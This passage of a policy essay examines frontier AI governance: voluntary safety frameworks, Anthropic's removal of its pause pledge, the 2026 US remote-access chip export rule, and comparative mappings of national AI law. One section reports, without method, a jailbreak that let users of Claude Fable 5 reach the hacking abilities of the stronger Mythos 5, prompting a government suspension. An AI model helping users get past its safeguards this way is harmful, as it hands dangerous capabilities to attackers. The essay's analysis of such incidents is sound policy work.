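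Some companies outside the United States have published frameworks, including NAVER, G42 and Cohere. However, G42 had an American partner to reassure, because Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024 under an agreement that included security assurances to the American government. Most companies in the Gulf wouldn't face that pressure. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which may ask to see a framework before they buy.

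The three Chinese companies without a published framework may still do some of the work in private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty AI agents, found safety frameworks for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, compared with half of all thirty. It also warned that Chinese developers might not document their compliance publicly. A company that expects questions from a ministry has less reason to publish its practices, so counting published documents may understate what it does, though it would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

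A company can also publish a framework without promising much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. They all work at SaferAI, the group whose low ratings CSIS reported. The scores were again low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording is often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

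### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

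Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage rivals to accept similar limits and governments to pass laws. Several rivals did publish frameworks, but the federal government had turned against regulation. The company said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

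Critics replied that the promise had mattered because rivals might be close. A developer that is well ahead can stop without losing its lead, so a promise that applies only then gives the public little protection when it needs it most. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told TIME he worried that without firm thresholds, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

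The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what the pledge was for. If it was meant to reduce the world's total risk, Anthropic's argument is reasonable, though it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which it has an interest in believing. If the pledge was meant to let outsiders rely on Anthropic whatever its competitors did, it failed, because the company withdrew it when it became expensive. Anthropic could still decide to pause, but outsiders can no longer accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't.

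California law did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise. Since January, the state had required large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it let them revise those frameworks if they published the new version and their reasons. To remove Anthropic's reason for withdrawing, a government would have had to impose the same limit on its competitors, including those in China, which California cannot do.

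### A first step, or a tool for powerful states

One conclusion is that voluntary commitments are a first step any country can use. They are quick, require no new agency, and let companies try different ways of keeping them before a legislature settles on one. Wang and colleagues add that such commitments can bring practices closer in countries with different legal systems. Critics can also hold a company to a specific promise, as the Midas Project did. Legislators in California and New York later turned the promise of a safety framework into law.

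The alternative view is that voluntary commitments work only where a government could credibly legislate against the companies that sign them. On this view, American companies keep some of their promises because the US federal government, California or the EU might otherwise force them to. A small country that secures the same commitments can't make that threat credibly. It could even end up worse off if a minister cites the commitments as a reason to do nothing more.

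The Seoul results don't fit either conclusion well. China's government has more power over Zhipu than the American government has over OpenAI, yet Zhipu had published no framework. France's Mistral missed the February 2025 deadline even though the EU had already passed the AI Act. So the power to legislate can't be enough. The state also has to care about the particular promise, and China had not even signed the governments' declaration. Britain's access to models before release suggests that a government doesn't always need the power to legislate if it offers something useful in return. But Britain is a rich country with good researchers and a large Google DeepMind office in London, so its experience is a poor guide to what Kenya could achieve.

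Whether a company keeps a voluntary commitment tends to depend on how much it burdens the business. Companies did well at describing their models' capabilities, which helps them sell, and badly at showing that they had secured their model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers. Anthropic gave up its most burdensome promise when competition became intense. Any country can probably get companies to make and keep promises that burden them little, many of which they would keep anyway. For a more burdensome promise, a country needs a way to make breaking it worse for the company than keeping it, or rivals who face the same limit, and few countries can arrange either alone.

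### A comparison that could settle it

The Paris Call offers a way to test whether voluntary commitments work outside their home country, because the same companies made the same promises to very different governments. Incident reports would be best to study, because a developer can tell one government about an incident while another learns of it only from the press.

Governments that signed could test whether the companies' promise to report serious incidents depends on the threat of a law by recording when OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tell them about each one. The test should leave out France, Finland and the Netherlands, because the AI Act already gives the EU a legal claim to these reports. The remaining countries include Japan, Britain and Canada, which could plausibly pass a law that would worry the companies, and Sierra Leone and Bahrain, which probably couldn't. If they all hear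 at about the same time, the promise works without the threat of a law. A long delay for Sierra Leone and Bahrain alone would suggest that the promise depends on that threat, though a company might also tell Japan first because it has more customers there. Comparing incidents that affect both countries equally would partly correct for this.

The test also has to include Google and Meta, which made no promise in Paris. If they inform Japan as quickly as OpenAI does, the Call probably isn't the reason OpenAI does so. With so few companies, one unusual incident could distort the result, so it might take several years to learn much. The governments would have to start recording dates now, and the Call doesn't require them to.

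## Whether export and cloud controls can be general requirements

American export law applies to the American chips in a Malaysian data centre, so the operator can't withdraw from it as a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment that becomes expensive. Malaysian voters can't repeal the law, and an operator that ignores it may never receive another American chip.

Export and cloud controls work only while the country imposing them controls the supply of something other countries need. That makes them far stronger than a promise, but it also makes it doubtful that every country could have them.

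### How American law follows a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the American export rules, which apply to goods even after the first sale. Sending a listed chip from California to Malaysia is an export. If the buyer sells it on to a company in Indonesia, that is a re-export, and if the buyer passes it to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence for each step.

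Many of these chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. BIS covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. According to the National Law Review, such a chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server. American export law often doesn't apply to foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but a seller can't rely on this exception if it knows the product is going to a prohibited use.

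BIS has also applied this reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 guidance described by Mondaq, it said that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made with American technology and without the necessary licences, so using them anywhere "risks violating" American law. On that view, a Malaysian operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would still be subject to the American rules.

Until November 2026, US export controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. Suspicion centred on Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with data centres in Malaysia, which bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US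 starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

BIS closed the gap by treating a change of use as a transfer. If a Malaysian operator takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS says the operator has transferred the chips and needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly allows this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule.

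### What the November rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

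TPP stands for total processing performance, a score for a single chip. It is the chip's theoretical top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so the threshold is

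12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips.

This matches TechCrunch's figure of "about 750" H100 or H200 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Older official numbers give nearly the same answer. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. Newer chips have higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold, around 330 for Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP each.

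A cluster of 750 H100s is small by frontier standards. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would need more than ten years to do the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under California's SB 53, and about thirteen months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The rule therefore covers many customers who are far from training a frontier model. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between sites that share work as a single system, because BIS counts such "linked data centers" together. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but practical for running many copies of a finished one.

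**Whose access counts.** A company's access counts toward the threshold if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 24 countries under an American arms embargo. The 24 include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as Cambodia, Haiti and Zimbabwe, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Access also counts if it is "for" such a company, as when a Brazilian start-up rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client.

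Law firms describe differently how computing access counts toward the threshold. In WilmerHale's summary, the threshold applies to the combined access of all such companies at a data centre, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group separately. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent a hundred H100s, the operator is over the threshold on the first reading and well under it on the second.

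The supplier has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't or can't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The American government can thus make a foreign data centre check its customers without contacting the operator, because the supplier will demand the records rather than risk breaking the law itself.

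Operators that already serve listed companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The one exception is computing used solely to run a "commercial recommender system". A Chinese-owned video app could rent thousands of chips to choose which clips to show people, but not to run a chatbot. The exception is uncertain because, as Katten points out, the rule's preamble seems to require these operators to get a licence after 90 days too.

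A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. The rule raised the number of countries subject to such licences from about 40 to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more. BIS reviews each application individually, considering how well the country enforces its own export controls and how far it cooperates with American officials.

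Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need this licence, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. In Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the region's data centres, an American cloud company can therefore receive its chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licensing decision. The exemption doesn't cover the worldwide control on remote access, so an American company running a data centre in Johor still needs a licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

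BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader plan that the Biden administration had published in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could get chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries could get almost none, and everyone else faced licences and national quotas. The standard quota was the 790,000,000 TPP mentioned above, and a government could double it by giving the US government certain assurances. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

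Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and American allies had already protested. The new approach sets no quota for most countries and focuses on who the end customer is. It is stricter in one respect, because the old rule, as WilmerHale notes, would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence, as a low-volume order.

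### What would happen if every country adopted it

One way to tell whether a rule could be a general requirement is to imagine that every country has adopted it and ask whether it would still achieve its purpose. This universalising test is related to Kant's test for moral principles, but the question here is practical.

As written, the November rule cannot be a general requirement, because China would have to deny chips to its own companies. A more sensible version would let each country write its own list of adversaries, but most countries' lists would have no effect. If Kenya forbade foreign data centres to serve a rival, operators could ignore the ban, because Kenya supplies nothing that a data centre needs.

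A few countries do have something to withhold, and their restrictions would conflict. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rule closely resembled the American one on foreign products. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, called China's rule a power grab, and China suspended it a month later as part of a truce. If both countries applied such rules to data centres, a Malaysian operator might need each country's permission to serve customers from the other.

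Only part of the November rule has this problem. The rule combines a know-your-customer duty with a denial list, and the two work very differently when more countries adopt them.

| Part of the rule | What a country needs to impose it | What happens if every country does |
|---|---|---|
| Operators find out who their customers are and who owns them | Authority over the data centres on its territory | It works better, because a customer with something to hide has nowhere else to go |
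| Operators watch for later changes of customer or use | The same, and officials who can follow up | It works better |
| Suppliers refuse companies from listed countries | Control over a scarce supply, and a judgement about who is a rival | The lists conflict, or have no effect |
| Companies from the home country are exempt | Control over a scarce supply | Each country favours its own companies, and the favours partly cancel out |

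The know-your-customer duty would require cloud providers, like banks under anti-money-laundering rules, to check their customers and keep records that investigators can use later. Checking everyone who rents a chip for an afternoon would cost a lot and reveal little, so a sensible version would apply only to large rentals. A government can impose this duty even if its country has no chip factory. Malaysia could require it of every data centre in Johor, including those that American companies run.

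It would also protect people outside Malaysia. Someone who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would look for the country with the fewest checks, so each additional country with the duty makes evasion harder. Many safety-framework duties don't add protection in this way when more countries adopt them, because one proper test in California already protects users elsewhere.

### Who decides that a customer is suspicious

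The split is less clean than the table suggests, because a duty to check customers has no effect until someone specifies what to check for. The November rule bases the check on the country of a customer's owners. A Norwegian cult that wanted help with a pathogen would therefore pass, while a Chinese hospital chain that rented 800 H100s to train a model on X-rays would put its data centre over the threshold.

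Earlier guidance from BIS, issued in May 2025, came closer to a test of conduct. It was concerned with models that might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but it treated training a model for a customer headquartered in China as a warning sign of such use. A version for every country would have to look for signs that don't depend on nationality, such as a false identity, a hidden owner, or a very large training run that the customer can't explain.

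Governments could abuse even this duty. One that jails journalists could call an exiled newspaper suspicious and use customer records to find its servers. The duty therefore also needs limits on what information officials may demand and how they may use it, and those limits depend on courts that many countries lack. So although any state could impose customer checks, people have good reason to want only some states to do so.

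Judgements about rivals also change quickly. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 directly to customers in China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. It said this would protect "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions sellers had to meet, such as describing the buyer's customer checks and showing that shipments would stay below half of what they sold to American customers, measured in TPP. Ten months later BIS restricted renting the same chips to the same companies in third countries. A Malaysian operator would have had trouble predicting this and could not have worked it out from facts about the technology, though an American official may see the policy as consistent, since buyers and renters both need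 permission.

### What a Malaysian or Brazilian operator gains from checking

The main benefit to operators is access to more chips. A supplier that has to prove it asked the right questions can more easily sell to an operator with good records. Katten also advises lenders to look at export compliance before they finance a data centre, so the records may make a loan cheaper. But both benefits exist because of the American rule. If Chinese chips became good enough to replace Nvidia's, and operators stopped worrying about BIS's warning over Huawei, operators would lose most of their reason to apply the American list.

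A data centre would still benefit from knowing its customers, because it would be less likely to be paid with stolen cards or to face a police investigation after a cyberattack from its servers. These benefits are a reason to check identities, but not to turn away a Chinese company that pays on time. For an operator in Johor, that company may be the best customer available.

The burden falls mostly on the operator. It may lose Chinese business and has to give its suppliers information about its customers, while American-owned competitors get their hardware without the country licence. The security benefit goes mainly to the United States. If the US government wanted operators to see the checks as fair, it could offer something in return, such as faster licences for operators of any nationality that pass an independent audit.

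Malaysia has shown some interest in supervising data centres for its own purposes. The Vanguard USA reported that, the week before the American rule came out, the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. A government with a strained power grid has reasons to want those numbers even if it doesn't care about American export law. But the timing weakens this evidence, because the rule was already expected and Malaysia was an obvious target.

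Malaysia's government, as well as its companies, is under pressure. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions against them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Anyone, including foreigners, may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. A Brazilian operator can therefore point out mistakes, but BIS has no obligation to Brazil if it ignores them.

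### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has also applied export law to the models themselves. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the stronger of the two, especially at hacking, and Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards for the public.

The US government's order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained.

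The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, a trusted partner had reported one that gave Fable users the abilities of Mythos, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the order removed one of several products with similar weaknesses. The government may have thought the weakness mattered more in this product because the underlying model was so much better at hacking.

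On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to selected organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Most of these promises resemble the voluntary commitments that developers had already made, but Anthropic made them while its best products were switched off.

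A jailbreak is a safety problem that has very little to do with nationality. The order as written barred a French engineer at Anthropic from using the model, even if her job was to repair the fault, but did not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak to attack a hospital. The order was probably designed this way because export law was the quickest tool available. No federal statute let officials block the release of a dangerous model, and the testing scheme that President Trump had set up ten days earlier was voluntary. Export law lets officials act within hours, against a single company, without publishing their reasons. It has also long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order applied inside Anthropic's own offices.

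EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At about the same time, the White House took a softer approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

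A foreign customer could contest almost none of this. The letter was addressed to Anthropic and its reasons were secret, so a bank in Nairobi that had built its fraud checks on Fable 5 could not appeal the order or rebut the evidence for it. If the order relied on the main export-control statute, even Anthropic would have had limited grounds for a lawsuit, because that statute exempts decisions under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The bank could ask for a refund or complain to Kenya's government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that AI companies consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality. With nationality checks, a future order could cut off the bank but not American users, and Anthropic would lose its strongest commercial reason to get the order lifted quickly.

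Most other states could not issue such an order. Kenya could ban Fable 5 within Kenya, and the European Commission can restrict a model in the EU, but neither can stop someone in Ohio or Osaka from using it. Only the government with power over the developer can do that, so in practice the United States could act against Anthropic and China against DeepSeek. It would be disastrous if every government with a frontier developer issued the same order. Each would reserve its best models for its own citizens, nearly every country would have no frontier models, and developers could no longer employ the foreign researchers they depend on.

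A more general rule is not hard to write. It could let the home government suspend a model for all users when there is evidence of a serious danger, and require the government to give reasons, tell other governments, and allow a quick appeal. Any country that might one day host a developer could adopt this rule, and people in other countries would have reason to welcome it. It would also have dealt with the jailbreak better than the order did, because it would have covered the criminal in Ohio.

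### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States has started looking for partners in its controls. In the San Francisco Declaration, dated 15 November 2026, it and nine partners pledged to fight the theft and smuggling of AI technology. BIS's announcement of the chip rule has the same date. The declaration followed Pax Silica, a partnership on minerals, chips and energy that the State Department launched in December 2025.

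China's complaint about closed and exclusive groupings has some merit, even though its own rare-earth rules undermine its case for open trade. Any country can agree to catch thieves, but a chip counts as smuggled only because some government has banned the shipment. If the US always decides which shipments are banned, its partners have agreed to enforce restrictions they didn't write.

Partnership with Washington brings some rewards, but not reliably. Under a July 2026 rule, BIS presumes that it will approve most chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), one of the nine partners, and some preapproved companies there need no licence. Singapore was among the first countries to join Pax Silica, but BIS still put it on the November list of five.

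Allies have more say when they control part of the supply. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Japanese companies dominate several other steps in chipmaking. When the United States wanted to keep such equipment from China, it had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments, which passed their own controls in 2023 after months of negotiation. Because the two countries' parliaments could repeal them, these controls are shared in a way that the rule on Malaysian data centres is not.

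### Collective security or one country's advantage

Defenders of the controls point out that no state has a duty to sell a rival the means to threaten it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Defenders argue that if selling the chips would be dangerous, renting them out by the thousand is hardly safer, so the remote-access rule only makes an existing policy consistent. They also argue that states that share a threat may pool their controls without their rival's consent, just as they may form a military alliance without it.

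Controls can also be defended on safety grounds. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because rivals were close behind. If controls keep Chinese developers well behind American ones, the leaders can slow down for testing without being overtaken. This works only if they use the time for testing, and the November rule doesn't require them to. Moolenaar praised the rule for protecting America's lead in the AI race.

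The defenders are convincing about American relations with China but much less so about relations with other countries. A right to refuse trade with an enemy doesn't obviously include a right to decide which customers a Brazilian company may serve. The defenders can answer that Brazil is free to buy other chips, but that freedom is rather limited, because the United States also warns people against using Huawei's chips and threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

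Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Nvidia has obvious commercial reasons to say so, but the usual form of the argument is worth taking seriously. Customers who can't rely on American chips will pay for developing Chinese ones, and once those are good enough the control will stop working. For now, the control seems to matter to Chinese companies. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were hurrying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips were just as good.

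Renting out chips also gives the United States a kind of control that selling them doesn't. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes and may notice an unusually large training run, but the United States can do neither with a chip in a Chinese data centre. If the rule pushes Chinese developers from rented American chips to their own, American officials will know less about what they are training. BIS could reply that a developer can copy its finished model out of the data centre long before being cut off. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly China can make enough good chips, which nobody outside its chip industry seems to know with much confidence.

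Older supply controls suggest how a denial list might become more general. The UN Security Council has banned arms sales to North Korea since 2006, and China voted for the ban. That list has far more authority than an American one, but China could veto its own addition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, relies less on lists. A handful of exporters founded it after India's nuclear test in 1974, and China joined in 2004. Since 1992 its members have generally agreed to supply only countries that accept international inspection of all their civilian nuclear sites, so a buyer can qualify by accepting inspection. But the members made an exception for India in 2008 under American pressure.

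A similar rule for chips would let any operator buy them if it identified its large customers, reported very large training runs and admitted inspectors. Malaysian, Brazilian and Chinese companies could all meet those conditions. The United States would then have to allow sales to Chinese companies that complied, which Congress is unlikely to accept while it wants the controls to preserve an American lead.

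## Whether adopting the same text gives the same protection

An American export rule can change what happens in a Malaysian data centre even if Malaysia's parliament does nothing. Most other frontier AI rules protect people in another country only if its own government adopts them and makes them work. If Brazil and Kenya both enacted California's incident-reporting duty word for word, it would be easy to confirm that they had adopted it but much harder to find out whether it made anyone there safer.

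Binding rules for frontier AI are too new to have produced many results. For now, researchers can compare the wording of the rules and study older fields where many countries adopted the same law decades ago.

### What twenty governments have written down

Schwab and colleagues published the broadest comparison of wording, a mapping, as a working paper in August 2026. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions: Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America; and Canada and Australia. The team chose these jurisdictions for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the sample may not be typical of middle powers.

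In June and July 2026, five researchers searched these places' laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: assessing risks to a whole sector or society, testing models or checking claims about them, banning dangerous uses or capabilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A document counted only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with a risk specific to such models. They found 101 such documents, containing 382 relevant provisions. For each provision, they recorded who has the duty, whether it is binding, and what happens if someone ignores it.

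Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 absences, where they found that a country had no rule. A researcher could record an absence only after searching every type of source for that country and showing the results to an outside expert. If the search was incomplete, the entry was "coverage uncertain". In most lists of AI laws, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, had no rules in any of the four areas. They acknowledge that a more thorough search could still overturn a recorded absence.

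Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen, apparently because it treats Taiwan's provisions on testing inconsistently.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those 85. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

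According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The main text is less clear, because it lists Article 30 of South Korea's AI Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the model. The summary may leave this article out because it appears to require companies only to make an effort to have certain systems certified in advance. Article 32 of the same act imposes a firmer duty but does not prescribe a particular test. South Korea therefore comes closest to the EU. The other eighteen jurisdictions have nothing comparable in force, apart from the EU law that applies in France and Germany.

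### Similar subjects, different force

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments' provisions cover the same subjects in similar terms but differ in whether anyone has to comply. The table shows what the provisions most often leave out.

| Area | What is usually missing |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require the results to go to a named authority |
| Testing and checking | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law, and 90 involve self-assessment |
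| Bans | 56% of the 127 bans don't say who would notice a breach |
| Reporting incidents | Only 3 of 27 provisions give both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

These gaps can make a rule almost useless. If no official has a right to see a company's assessment of its model, the company could find a serious danger and file the report away. Governments also name tests without saying what counts as passing them. Only two provisions in the sample call for measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is the main question when someone asks it for help with a weapon.

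Even governments that worry about the same danger ask for different things, so a developer could satisfy one and fail another. Loss of control is an example. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when a developer should not proceed.

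The number of provisions a country has is a poor guide to their force. Britain has 44, more than almost anywhere else in the sample, and twelve are binding. But all twelve are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The mapping records only the text of documents, so it can also underestimate a rule's force. None of Japan's 25 relevant provisions is binding, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's AI guidance, although the guidance is formally soft law. The mapping can equally overestimate a rule's force, because a binding duty may go unenforced if the office in charge has no staff. The researchers recorded each body's legal powers but not its budget or expertise.

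The researchers built their four areas partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them so completely. They also left out military rules, voluntary company commitments and duties to report near misses. A language model proposed the coding for about four in five records, though a researcher checked each one against the original document. These limitations do little to weaken the main finding that binding duties on developers are rare, but small differences between countries may not be meaningful.

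### Countries that copied whole legal codes

Countries around the world adopted European legal codes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often because a colonial power imposed them. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) used this history to test whether the way a country receives foreign law affects how well its legal institutions work. It compared 49 countries statistically, whereas earlier work on legal transplants had offered examples on both sides.

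Ten of those countries, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their legal systems largely at home. The other 39 had taken theirs from abroad. Berkowitz and colleagues classed eleven of the 39 as receptive, because these countries had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Japan, for example, studied several foreign models before adopting its codes and allowed for local custom. In Australia, British settlers brought law they already knew.

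They classed the remaining 28 as unreceptive. Colombia, for example, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly and seems to have made its few changes without considering how they would affect business.

The researchers measured how well legal institutions worked by combining five ratings from 1980 to 1995: court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, the risk of the government seizing property, and the risk of it breaking contracts. After accounting for OECD membership and each country's legal family, such as English or French law, they found that unreceptive countries scored about 70% of a standard deviation lower than the countries of origin, which is a large gap. Receptive countries scored no worse than the countries of origin.

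On average, the unreceptive countries' laws protected shareholders about as well as the laws of the countries of origin, and creditors slightly better, though neither difference was statistically significant. So the gap did not come from worse statutes, at least in these two areas. Receiving French rather than English law also lowered the score, but by less than being unreceptive did.

The researchers found that poor reception lowered incomes only by weakening legal institutions. They estimated that if Colombia had received its law well, its income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400.

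This estimate deserves a lot of caution, because the effects of how a country received its law are very hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to it. Seven of the eleven receptive countries qualified because their people were familiar with the law, and all seven were in western Europe or had large populations of British settlers. They differed from most colonies in wealth, education and who held power. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued at about the same time that the institutions European settlers set up had lasting effects, which could explain much of the same pattern. The estimate also relies on classifications made by researchers who already knew which countries had prospered.

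Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan don't fit this pattern well. All four count as unreceptive, but each later built effective courts, so a poor start evidently doesn't determine the outcome.

Legislators can't do much about whether citizens already know a foreign legal system, but they can adapt the law. Only four countries (Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan) counted as receptive through adaptation alone, so the evidence is thin. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest training local officials and lawyers before adopting a foreign law, so that they can decide how to change it. This still seems sensible, although the data can't prove it.

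### Anti-money-laundering laws and their results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, is a closer precedent because it set out to spread one standard worldwide. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks check customers, when they report suspicious payments, and how officials find out who really owns a company. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them.

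FATF and its regional partners rate each country on technical compliance, meaning whether it has the right laws and regulations, and on effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and regulations work. Nobody yet rates countries' AI rules this way.

Countries are rated much higher for having laws against money laundering than for how well those laws work. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries evaluated, 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering, and only 10% supervised those businesses effectively. About half had adequate laws on identifying the owners of companies, but only 9% enforced them with substantial effect. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

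Part of the gap comes from timing. FATF updated the legal ratings when countries fixed their laws, but the effectiveness ratings came from the original evaluations, some of which were years old. Some countries had probably improved since then.

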